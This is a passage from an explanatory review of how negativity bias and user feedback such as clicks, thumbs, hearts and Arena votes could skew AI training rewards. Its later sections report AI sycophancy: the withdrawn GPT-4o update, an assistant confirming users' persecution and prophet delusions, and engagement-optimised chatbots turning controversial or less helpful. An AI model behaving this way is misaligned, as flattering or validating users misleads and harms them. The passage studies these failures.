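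The difference between impulse and choice matters more for AI training, because a developer receives only the final click. If people correct a negative impulse within a second or two, a paid rater who reads two answers in full has plenty of time to correct it, but someone scrolling through a feed may not. This would favour the signal view. However, classifying a face is very different from judging a paragraph, and the experiment didn't vary how much time people had.

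### Where people lean toward the positive

Rozin and Royzman acknowledge that they are describing negativity bias as a general tendency "in the face of documented evidence for the opposite tendency". The book *The Pollyanna Principle* (1978) collects examples of that opposite tendency, in which people use positive words more often than negative ones, report more good experiences than bad, and see the world in a favourable light.

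People can use positive words more often than negative ones and still give more weight to the negative ones. Rozin and Royzman adopt an explanation from the psychologist Guido Peeters and colleagues, who observe that bad events are rarer than good ones, so it makes sense to expect things to go well while watching for the rare danger. The frequency of positive words is therefore weak evidence of how much weight people give to a negative one. It may even add to that weight, because a rare event is more informative than a common one. Similarly, people might notice a bleak reply more if it came from a usually cheerful chatbot than from a gloomy one.

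Word frequency matters more for a model's training text than for the choice of raters, but age could matter for both raters and users. A 2014 meta-analysis by Reed and colleagues reported that people shift toward positive over negative material as they get older. It didn't measure responses to neutral material, so it can't show whether older people are drawn to positive material or avoid negative material. If the shift extends to ratings, retired raters would favour the reassuring headache answer more than students would, and a developer that relied on students would get a reward that favours comfort less than many of its older users might like.

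Evidence on other differences between people is too inconsistent to guide the hiring of raters. Brown and colleagues found higher loss aversion in studies of the general population than in studies of university students. Yet Chapman and colleagues (2024) found that about a quarter of people in college-aged laboratory samples weigh gains more heavily than losses, a smaller share than in the general population, which suggests that students are more loss averse. Anxiety is no better a guide, because anxious people differ so much in how they respond to the same threat. Developers would learn more by having different groups rate the same pairs of answers than by recruiting raters based on these averages.

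### Corns's objection and the problem of matching

Corns would drop the general principle of negativity bias, partly because supporters have counted opposite results as evidence for it. Baumeister and colleagues treat slower, more thorough processing of bad information as a sign of its strength, but elsewhere they treat faster processing the same way. If a difference in either direction counts as support, comparing processing speeds can't test the principle.

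It is also unclear what counts as "good" or "bad". Corns asks how to classify reading a colleague's detailed criticism of a draft, which is both unpleasant and useful. Supporters of negativity bias cite a conditioning experiment in which the "good" stimulus was a sugary substance that participants said tasted unpleasant.

The difficulty is greatest when researchers have to match a bad event and a good one for size. Suppose an insult from a partner upsets someone for a week, while a hug cheers them up for an hour. Bad may be stronger than good, or the insult may have been the bigger event. Researchers can't tell which if their only measure of an event's size is the reaction to it. Corns adds that surprise may account for the difference, because people expect hugs from a partner and don't expect insults. Matching is also a problem for trauma, which Baumeister and colleagues say has no positive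 counterpart. Without one, trauma can't show that the bad member of a pair is stronger.

*Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, a British Psychological Society interview with a 2001 review co-author, defends the principle. It says that a general rule in psychology assumes all else is equal, and that neither the review nor other researchers since have found a genuine exception under that assumption. This doesn't answer Corns, who doubts that anyone has shown all else to be equal.

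Rozin and Royzman, writing before Corns, have a better answer. One of the ways they list to compare good and bad measures size on an outside scale, such as money, instead of by people's reactions. A $100 loss may disrupt someone's life more than a $100 gain improves it, but λ still describes the trades that person will accept. Another, the test for dominance, does rely on reactions. People first say which gain would feel as good as a given loss feels bad, then judge the two together. If the pair still feels negative, a difference in felt size can't be the reason, because the person has already matched them. The test assumes people can compare pleasure with pain on one scale, and it doesn't rule out surprise as the cause.

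These methods support particular claims about particular measures, and Corns leaves room for such claims. One of the narrower hypotheses Corns lists is that people remember events they judge negative better than events they judge positive. Corns's argument therefore counts against inferring a bias in chatbot ratings from a general law that bad is stronger than good, but it is a much weaker objection to direct tests. A developer who wants to know whether raters favor alarming answers can show them two answers about a headache with the same facts and warning signs, one calm and one alarming, and count how often they choose each. This test doesn't depend on a theory of how bad a headache is compared with how good a holiday is.

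### Judgement, attention and complaint

Of the three meanings of negativity bias in AI training, bias in judgement is the best supported, at least for people weighing their own gains and losses. Most estimates agree on its direction, and it remains after reasonable allowances for publication bias. It is weaker when the stakes are small, and that raters share it is still an assumption. Even if they do, it would do little to support the inheritance view, because raters may treat gloom as a flaw and penalize it.

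The evidence that threats attract more attention than pleasant things is weaker than the idea's reputation suggests. This is a problem for the signal view, which relies on threats drawing attention. Its supporters can fairly reply that briefly showing someone an angry face has little in common with a news feed, where people read a headline, wonder about it and decide whether to tap. Headline experiments such as Upworthy's measure that decision directly.

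Dissatisfied people's readiness to complain is a separate kind of negativity bias. Loss aversion and attention to threat don't explain who chooses to press a feedback button, and the evidence for this readiness still comes mainly from the chat logs and coding sessions in which users criticised more than they praised.

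## What headline experiments show about clicks and shares

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, promoted uplifting stories on social media and at its peak reached more people than the *New York Times*. It chose its headlines by experiment. Editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. Researchers later published an archive of more than 32,000 of these tests.

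Ordinary traffic figures can't separate the effect of a headline from the effect of its story. A report of a plane crash may get more clicks than one about a school garden because the crash is more important, whatever the wording. Upworthy's tests compared headlines for the same story. For a story about the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage, one headline was "WOW: Supreme Court Have Made Millions Of Us Very, Very Happy". Another was about how people would look back and be "Embarrassed As Hell It Even Existed".

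### What one negative word is worth

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to test whether negative words attract clicks. They developed their hypotheses and methods on a small part of the data and received the rest only after a journal had accepted the plan, so they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. The main data covered 22,743 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. After they removed the many tests that varied only the picture, 12,448 remained, with 53,699 headlines that were shown 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

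The team calculated the percentages of positive and negative words in each headline, using a standard list of 620 positive words, such as "love", and 744 negative ones, such as "wrong". A word shortly after "not" or "no" counted as its opposite, so "not happy" was negative. This measure of tone is crude, and it agreed only moderately with the ratings of eight human judges (a correlation of 0.30).

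The team then fitted a regression, which in outline was

log-odds of a click = story baseline + a × positive share + b × negative share + controls

The model let the baseline click-through rate vary by story, since some stories are more interesting than others, and controlled for the headline's length, its reading difficulty and how long Upworthy had been running. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. In a second version of the model, which let the effects differ from story to story, negative words again raised the rate and positive words lowered it, but the two effects were about equal in size.

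Those percentages are relative to a low average click-through rate of 1.39%, or 139 clicks for every 10,000 showings. One negative word raises that to about 142 clicks, and one positive word lowers it to just under 138. Robertson and colleagues consider changes of 1 to 2% meaningful by the standards of earlier research on negative news. A publisher with 100 million showings would gain about 32,000 clicks from one negative word per headline.

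The effect of one negative word is too small to detect reliably in a single test. Upworthy showed each headline about 3,800 times on average, and with that many showings, chance typically moves the click-through rate by about 0.19 percentage points, six times as much as a negative word does. If two headlines were otherwise equally good, the one with an extra negative word would win about 55 tests out of 100. A developer who recorded only the winners, as the Meta team did with ads, would get very noisy data that leaned slightly toward negative headlines.

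Other differences between headlines mattered far more. Of four headlines for one story about a child and some cartoons, the best and the worst were both gloomy. The best ended "But It Still Crushed Me" and had a click rate of 1.10%. The worst included the words "Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In" and had a click rate of 0.66%.

### Sadness, fear and anger

Robertson and colleagues used a second word list, which links words to particular emotions. They had predicted that words of sadness, fear and anger would raise clicks and that words of joy would lower them. The predictions held for sadness and joy. Words of fear lowered clicks instead, and the result for anger was inconclusive.

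The table shows how much the odds of a click changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each headline feature. The figures come from several versions of the regression.

| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Length | +4.1% |
| Negative words | +1.5% |
| Sadness words | +0.7% |
| Anger words | No clear effect |
| Fear words | −0.7% |
| Positive words | −0.8% |
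| Joy words | −0.9% |
| Moral words | −2.4% |

Negative words did affect clicks, but headline length had more than two and a half times as large an effect. The Upworthy results therefore favour the sceptical view.

The result for fear fits poorly with the signal view, according to which alarm should win clicks. It is also the result most relevant to the alarming headache answer. If fear words generally put readers off, a system trained on clicks might become mournful but not alarmist. It might even warn too little, which is what people who hold the precaution view worry about.

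Robertson and colleagues scored each emotion as a share of the emotional words in a headline and left out headlines that had none, so their fear result compares frightening wording with other emotional wording, such as sad wording. It doesn't show that a frightening headline gets fewer clicks than a neutral one. The word list's fear scores also correlated only weakly with human judgements (0.29). The team used software to sort the headlines into seven topics, including entertainment, parenting, and government and the economy, but none of the seven was health. Readers may respond differently to a warning that could save their life.

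Anger had no clear effect on clicks, but the plausible range was too wide to rule out a small effect in either direction. In a more exploratory analysis of compound emotions, headlines expressing outrage or disapproval got more clicks. Moral language by itself lowered clicks, and it made negative words in the same headline less effective at attracting them, although earlier research had found that moral language helps posts spread on social media.

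### A fault in the archive and a second way of scoring

The argument depends on random assignment, which probably failed for part of the archive. In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report a likely fault in 7,004 tests (22% of the total), all from the period 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. They advise leaving these tests out of causal research.

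The likely cause is a cache, an outside service that stored copies of Upworthy's pages to cope with bursts of traffic. Matias explains that the cache seems to have stored a page with one headline, served it to every visitor until the copy expired, and then stored a page with another. Lunchtime readers might then have seen one headline and late-night readers another. The researchers never found the faulty setting, but the imbalance between headlines varied with the hour at which Upworthy published a test, as it would if a cache were the cause.

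Matias's team alerted seven groups that had published causal research based on the archive. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, also found that negative emotion words and greater length raise clicks, and its results were nearly identical when its team left out the suspect tests. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring about the statistics, but it is not independent evidence about readers, because both used the same tests from the same site. *The Language That Drives Engagement*, another large study of Upworthy headlines, has the same limitation.

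Another concern is that the word list ignores context. "Pretty" was the second most common positive word in the headlines, and it counted as positive even in "pretty awful". Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original results using both the published code and their own. They then had two large language models score the headlines for meaning and reran the analysis. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer.

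In *Response to Replication Report of "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (2025), Robertson and colleagues welcomed the replication and called their main claim, that negative language drives news consumption, highly robust. That is fair, but the original paper's second claim, that positive words reduce clicks, now seems to depend on how positive language is measured. If the language models' scores are the better measure, negative language increases clicks on Upworthy, while positive headlines get about as many clicks as neutral ones.

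### Negativity about other people

Counting negative words also doesn't show whom a headline is negative about. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) distinguished negative language from mentions of a social identity in 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, identity language alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%, close to the sum of the separate effects.

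The target of the negativity made the biggest difference. Negativity about groups the reader doesn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own groups. At Upworthy's average click rate, those increases amount to about 20 and 2 extra clicks per 10,000 showings.

This content is hostile rather than gloomy or threatening, and it gained several times as much as a single negative word did. Of the earlier example sentences about headaches, the complaint about dismissive doctors is therefore the most likely to benefit, if readers see doctors as the other side. General negativity bias doesn't explain the gap, because it would also make criticism of one's own group attractive. Loyalty to one's group, or enjoyment of seeing rivals criticised, seems a better explanation.

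### Likes, replies and shares

Clicks on headlines are private, while likes, replies and shares are visible to others, and people use them partly to show what they stand for. Robertson and colleagues suggest this difference as a reason why fear and anger, which earlier studies had linked to sharing, did not raise clicks on Upworthy. People also share only a fraction of what they read.

Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson (2025), in *Sentiment-Driven Differential Engagement*, provide the best comparison of public responses such as likes, retweets, replies and quotes. They collected 5.8 million posts by 1,806 American news publishers on X, formerly Twitter, from December 2022 to May 2023, and used a language model to label each post as positive, neutral or negative. They then divided each count of likes, retweets, replies and quotes by views, so that posts shown to more people did not automatically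 look more engaging.

Some publishers have much more active followers than others, so the researchers compared each post only with posts from the same publisher. For negative posts, their measure, delta, is the chance that a randomly chosen negative post has a higher rate than a randomly chosen post of any kind from the same publisher, minus the chance that it has a lower rate. Delta ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that being negative makes no difference.

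Positive posts got more likes. Their median delta for likes was 0.07, and it was above zero for 76% of publishers, while for negative posts it was mostly below zero. Negative posts got more retweets, replies and quotes than positive ones, with the widest gap for replies and the narrowest for quotes. These differences are modest. If ties are rare, a delta of 0.07 means that a positive post gets more likes than a randomly chosen one about 53 or 54 times in 100.

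When all four types of interaction were added together, positive and negative posts did about equally well, and both did better than neutral ones. A reward based on total interactions would therefore favour both positive and negative posts over neutral ones. A reward that counted a reply as worth several likes would lean toward negative posts, even with the same users and posts.

The balance also depended on the audience. Negative posts got the most engagement for publishers that a media-rating site places on the far left and for those it places on the far right, while positive posts did best for the rest. Negative posts had a delta of 0.11 for Fox News but only 0.01 for CNN, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of publisher shrank only a little when Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson compared posts on the same topics.

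This study was observational, unlike Upworthy's tests. The posts covered different events, X's algorithm determined who saw them, and a publisher's negative posts may have been about its most important news. Replies are also hard to interpret. Someone who replies to a report of a shooting may be grieving, arguing with the publisher or correcting a mistake, and none of these is a request for more such reports.

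The measured effect of negativity is much larger for shares than for clicks. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) combined 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites with 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. Users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news*, David Stillwell, one of the researchers, says that fear of seeming "a downer" to friends might have stopped people from sharing negative news, but evidently didn't.

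The 1.91 figure for sharing and Upworthy's 2.3% for clicking can't be used to compare how biased the two behaviors are, because the first compares whole articles about different events and the second isolates a single word in headlines for the same event. Wars and deaths are important as well as negative, and people may share articles about them for their importance. The size of the sharing effect also varied by news site and platform.

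In an older study, *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman examined nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found instead that positive ones were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list. Articles that evoked emotions that stir people up, such as awe, anger and anxiety, were also more likely to make the list, while sad articles were less likely to. The Upworthy results were almost the reverse, with sadness raising clicks and fear lowering them.

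The two sharing studies may disagree because emailing an article to a friend is like giving a present, while posting a link is more like making a public statement. Social media and the news also changed a good deal between the two studies. There is more agreement about arousal, meaning how much an emotion stirs people up. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* reports that in a study of news on social media, high-arousal negative posts were the most likely to go viral, and their advantage grew over time even among politically balanced sources. Anger and anxiety seem to help an article spread, whether or not negativity in general does.

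### Beyond Upworthy

Upworthy was one site with an unusual style and an audience that liked it. The best evidence on whether its readers were typical comes from *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, which analyses more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative language had no effect on engagement, but the effect differed sharply between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why.

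An average of zero over so many sites is strong evidence against treating the Upworthy result as a general law, but it doesn't contradict the result itself. If negative wording helps on some sites and hurts on others, Upworthy may have been one where it helps.

Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest an explanation for the differences between sites. In several of them, participants imagined looking for either trustworthy news or entertainment, then rated how likely they were to read various articles. One headline plainly announced a NASA briefing about Mars, while another began "Critics Slam NASA's Reckless Mars Plan". People looking for trustworthy news tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, and were less willing to read on. The same language could make an article more appealing to people looking for entertainment. These ratings are stated intentions,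 not clicks, and the headline tests don't record what readers wanted, so the explanation fits the differences between sites but is unproven.

Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences between users in how strongly they favour negative news. A single reward learned from everyone's clicks would apply the average preference to every user.

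In a small study, *Negativity sells?*, Trattner (2024) had ChatGPT-4 rewrite *Washington Post* headlines on abortion, economics or gun control in a positive or negative style, and paired them with a positive picture, a negative picture or none. Each of 300 people read three articles on a topic they had chosen. Negative headlines and pictures produced negative emotions and made people more willing to pay for the news service, while positive ones had little effect. Reiss and Roggenkamp similarly found that negative wording mattered and positive wording didn't. But Trattner's participants had to read the articles, so the study can't show what they would have clicked, and people who say they would pay may not do so.

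Timing also complicates the results, because headlines late in Upworthy's run got far fewer clicks than early ones. The odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation of time, many times the effect of any emotional wording. Robertson and colleagues suspect that the style worked best while it was new. Facebook also changed its algorithm in response to Upworthy's methods.

Since then, other publishers have adopted much of Upworthy's style. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) tracked about 40 million English-language headlines over two decades. According to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, the study used Upworthy as its standard example of clickbait and found that news headlines had grown more like Upworthy's on most measures. This makes the Upworthy tests more relevant to today's headlines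 than their age suggests. It may also mean that a technique that worked in 2013 now has to compete with many other headlines that use it.

Upworthy varied the wording of headlines for the same story, while a modern feed chooses between stories. Showing a reader a murder instead of a museum opening changes the mood far more than changing one word in fifteen, so the 2.3% may greatly understate what a feed could gain from negative material. However, a headline test counts only the clicks from one showing and misses readers who later stop visiting. *The Paradox of Negative News* argues that people are drawn to negative news at first but start to avoid the news after enough of it.

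The headline experiments apply even less directly to chatbots. The closest match to an Upworthy headline is text that a model writes to get a click, such as an advertisement, a notification or a suggested next question. A developer could easily run the same sort of test on that text to see whether negative wording gets more clicks. An answer to a question doesn't have to compete for a click, because the user has already decided to read it. Somebody who asks about a three-day headache also wants information they can trust, and *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* suggests that alarming language puts people off when they are in that frame of mind. Its experiments found this effect even for important public issues.

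## Which way ratings and user feedback lean

Arena visitors vote after seeing full answers from two unnamed models, whereas people click on a headline before seeing the article. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used these votes to estimate how much an answer's tone affects its chance of winning. Cheerful answers did somewhat better than neutral ones, and mildly negative answers did worse.

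### Tone in Arena votes

Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression in which each model's score is its strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style, so that long or neatly formatted answers wouldn't inflate that score. In outline, their formula is

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + g₁ × length difference + g₂ × heading difference + …

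The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients (the g's) together. A positive coefficient means that, between equally strong models, voters favour the answer with more of that feature. Length is measured as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 words therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 words (0.02).

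Chen and colleagues added emoji counts and the five tone labels to the formula. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the labels, with instructions to judge only the tone of the chatbot's replies and ignore how positive or negative the subject was. A calm explanation of brain tumours would be labelled neutral. "Negative" meant slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or clearly critical.

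| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient with only emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headings | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
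| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Both positive tones helped answers win votes, while neutral and negative tones hurt their chances. Emojis made almost no difference, so they don't explain voters' preference for cheerful answers. The coefficient for length was about eight times as large as the one for a very positive tone, which supports the sceptic's claim that other distortions matter more than valence. The benefit of a positive tone also shrank when the regression included length and formatting, evidently because cheerful answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted and win some of their votes for that reason.

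Adjusting for style, emojis and tone together changed the ranking of models. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that this version of Llama was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Its fall suggests that some of the gain from Meta's customisation came from style.

The unadjusted win rates show much larger differences. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from users who ask for abuse with prompts such as "Roast me", for which a harsh reply is a good answer.

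### Is it the tone or the answer?

The regression adjusts for each model's overall strength, but not for whether it got a particular question right. LMArena published a sample answer for each tone, and two of them differ in correctness as well as tone. The "negative" sample answers a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. It opens with a remark that there was no need to mention that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. Most voters would reject that answer in any tone. The "very negative" sample answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, bluntly but correctly calling the question nonsense.

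Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed about 85,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and adjusted for more of these differences. The analysis accounts for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's length, formatting and reading difficulty, and it lets tastes vary with the question and between users. In the main version, the coefficients relative to a neutral tone were 0.054 for a positive tone and −0.337 for a negative one. If two answers were otherwise alike and one had to win, a positive answer would beat a neutral one about 51% of the time, and a negative answer would do so about 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues' unadjusted figures are 59% and 36%. The two analyses define tone differently, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent effect of tone comes from other features of the answers.

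In Caoui's results, voters penalize a negative tone about six times as much as they reward a positive one. This looks like negativity bias in judgement, but it counts against the inheritance view because voters are penalizing negativity itself.

The asymmetry is less certain than the general direction. In simpler versions of the analysis, which don't let tastes vary with the question, the bonus for a positive tone was 0.18 to 0.19, and there was no clear penalty for a negative one. Requests for insults and dark jokes may hide the penalty when the analysis treats all questions alike. Negative and positive answers may also differ in strength. Caoui's example of a negative answer, "this is a terrible idea", is more strongly negative than "insightful question" is positive.

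Tastes also vary widely. If the estimated spread is right, about a fifth of voters would prefer a negative tone to a neutral one, and about 45% would prefer a neutral tone to a positive one. A reward learned from everyone's votes would make a model slightly more cheerful for all of them. Arena's visitors, many of them engineers and researchers, may also not have typical tastes.

### Warnings and hedges

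None of this shows how voters respond to threatening content. Arena deliberately labels tone without regard to the answer's subject, and Caoui's labels mix criticism with emotional intensity. The alarming headache answer could get a neutral label if its wording were clinical, even though it opens with brain tumours.

Caoui also examined hedging, the closest measure to caution. Tentative answers, with phrases such as "this might help" or "I don't know", had a coefficient of −0.215 relative to answers that were neither tentative nor assertive, and they did worse across all kinds of questions. Assertive answers had a smaller penalty of 0.044. A warning can be assertive, as in "go to hospital now", so the penalty on hedging is not a penalty on warnings. It may hurt the calm headache answer more, because an honest answer has to say that the cause is probably tension or migraine. A reward that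 penalises "probably" would favour confident reassurance or confident alarm over an accurate statement of the odds.

Other preference datasets provide little more evidence about threat. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) used a language model to find features that distinguish texts, then estimated how well each one predicts people's preferences. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, the three strongest features were educational content (0.283), signs of a misunderstanding (−0.215) and clearly separated sections (0.206). In SHP, which is based on votes on Reddit comments, they were surprise (0.217), a lack of detail (−0.172) and greater length (0.170). None of these features is about danger or gloom. Surprise is the most likely to favour alarming responses, since a frightening diagnosis is often unexpected, but good news is often unexpected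 too.

These analyses don't establish whether raters favour an answer because it mentions a danger. The available evidence on comparisons is about the manner of answers, and it points mildly toward a preference for a positive manner.

### Thumbs and the user's own mood

Training directly on users' approval can contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

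A small increase in a useful signal's weight can do harm, even if the signal itself doesn't change. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, the frank reply scores 0.05 points higher overall. If its weight rises to 0.7, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin.

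Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it sided with the users and released the model. Two days after finishing the rollout, it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage until it could restore the previous version. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

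The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups tends to do well on a test that counts them.

The model also fuelled users' anger, which is easier to explain if users reward agreement than if they reward cheerfulness. If one person writes, "I'm sure this headache is a tumour," and another writes, "It's just a headache, I'm not seeing anyone about it," a model that agrees with both will alarm the first and falsely reassure the second. Its average tone across the two conversations may be neutral, so a developer who tracked only that average would see no skew, even though each reply leaned further in the direction of that user's mood.

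*Who's in Charge?* found this kind of agreement with both frightening and flattering beliefs among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were following them. The assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, users believed they were prophets or divine beings, and the assistant confirmed that too.

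Such cases are rare, with the most severe distortions of reality appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got thumbs-ups at above-average rates. This shows that users can approve of harmful conversations, and some of the harmful conversations in this category are full of threat. The result covers the whole category, though, so it doesn't show that people with persecution fears in particular gave more thumbs-ups.

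This complicates the signal view's prediction that ratings lean toward the positive. Ratings do favor answers that please the user, but a frightened or angry user may prefer a negative answer.

### Hearts and replies

Training on "Love" hearts had a different effect from training on thumbs ratings. Han and colleagues at Meta compared a baseline model with two versions rewarded for predicted hearts as well as helpfulness and safety, one with a moderate weight on hearts and the other with a heavy weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

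| Measure | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |

Because only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The gain from the moderate weight is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1% to 19%. The loss of helpfulness affected every kind of user, including those who would never press a heart.

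Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were associated with users returning. New users whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. A similar difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and a similar difference in thumbs-downs went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy an assistant are probably more likely both to send hearts and to return.

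The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart after being refused. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to correct for them. Even so, both heart-trained versions scored somewhat lower on safety than the baseline. People who hold the precaution view worry about this kind of positive skew, because necessary bad news and necessary refusals both get few hearts.

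GPT-4o had reinforced users' negative moods, but in one of Meta's examples the heart model gave a higher score to a reply that tried to lift the user's mood. The user had said that their day was going badly. The baseline model expressed sympathy and asked what was on their mind. The higher-scoring reply left out the question and added that "tough times are temporary", with a list of resources. The heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so they had less chance to find out what was wrong.

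Rewarding a chatbot for getting replies or prolonging conversations can make it more hostile. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers chose among a chatbot's possible messages by predicting how users would respond. Choosing messages that were likely to get a reply or prolong the conversation tended to make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly. Choosing by the likelihood of a reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocation makes people answer. Negative posts on X also attracted more replies than positive ones.

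### Who complains, and about what

Most feedback in chat logs comes as ordinary messages rather than button clicks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched a million conversations from Arena's site for messages that reacted to the previous answer. They found about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative for every positive.

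That ratio exaggerates how often people complain, because "negative" covers several milder things. The team also read a small sample by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback:

- In 37, the user repeated or rephrased the request.
- In 24, the user asked for clarification.
- In 31, the user said that the answer was wrong, with or without a correction.
- In 9, the user praised the answer or gave thanks.

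Only the 31 messages that called an answer wrong are plainly complaints, since someone who asks "Are you sure?" may be fairly satisfied. Those 31 outnumber the praise by about three to one. The automatic search was also unreliable, and only 43% of what it found in the hand-checked sample matched the human reading. But it didn't confuse positive feedback with negative, so the imbalance is probably real.

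Older experiments found the opposite imbalance. In the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards and punishments, and people sent more rewards. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who also studied people training software agents by hand, later identified a problem with this imbalance. An agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible may go round in circles instead of finishing its task, because finishing ends the rewards.

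The difference probably comes from people's goals, since a teacher is trying to encourage a learner while a chatbot user just wants an answer. The same person could be generous in one setting and critical in the other, so neither imbalance shows a fixed human tendency toward praise or blame.

Chat feedback has had mixed value for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had been trained only to continue text, not to hold a conversation, so almost any set of reasonable chatbot answers might have improved them.

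*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested the approach on Vicuna, which had already learned to chat, and on one of the same basic models. Training toward praised answers and away from criticised ones improved the basic model's score on a set of short questions but left Vicuna's almost unchanged. On WildBench, a harder test built from real requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from Arena's site and to 24.3 with feedback from another collection, WildChat.

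The team also used the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers to fix the stated problems, then trained Vicuna on the rewrites. On short questions, this worked better than training on the stronger model's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests, but it did worse on WildBench. One possible explanation is that complaints often reveal something the user forgot to ask for, and a model that learns to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

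Users in these logs don't seem to complain mainly about models being too cautious. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers the team sampled, and they were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback or none. Praise was more worrying because, on Arena's site, many of the messages that led to it came from people who were trying to get a model past its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. A reward that counts their praise as approval would teach the model to help with harmful requests.

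## What audits of reward models and trained models find

Anyone with access to a reward model can test what it has learned by giving it an answer and reading the score. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models this way, using every one-word answer in the models' vocabularies. Most of the models distinguished more finely among good things than among bad things.

### Every possible one-word answer

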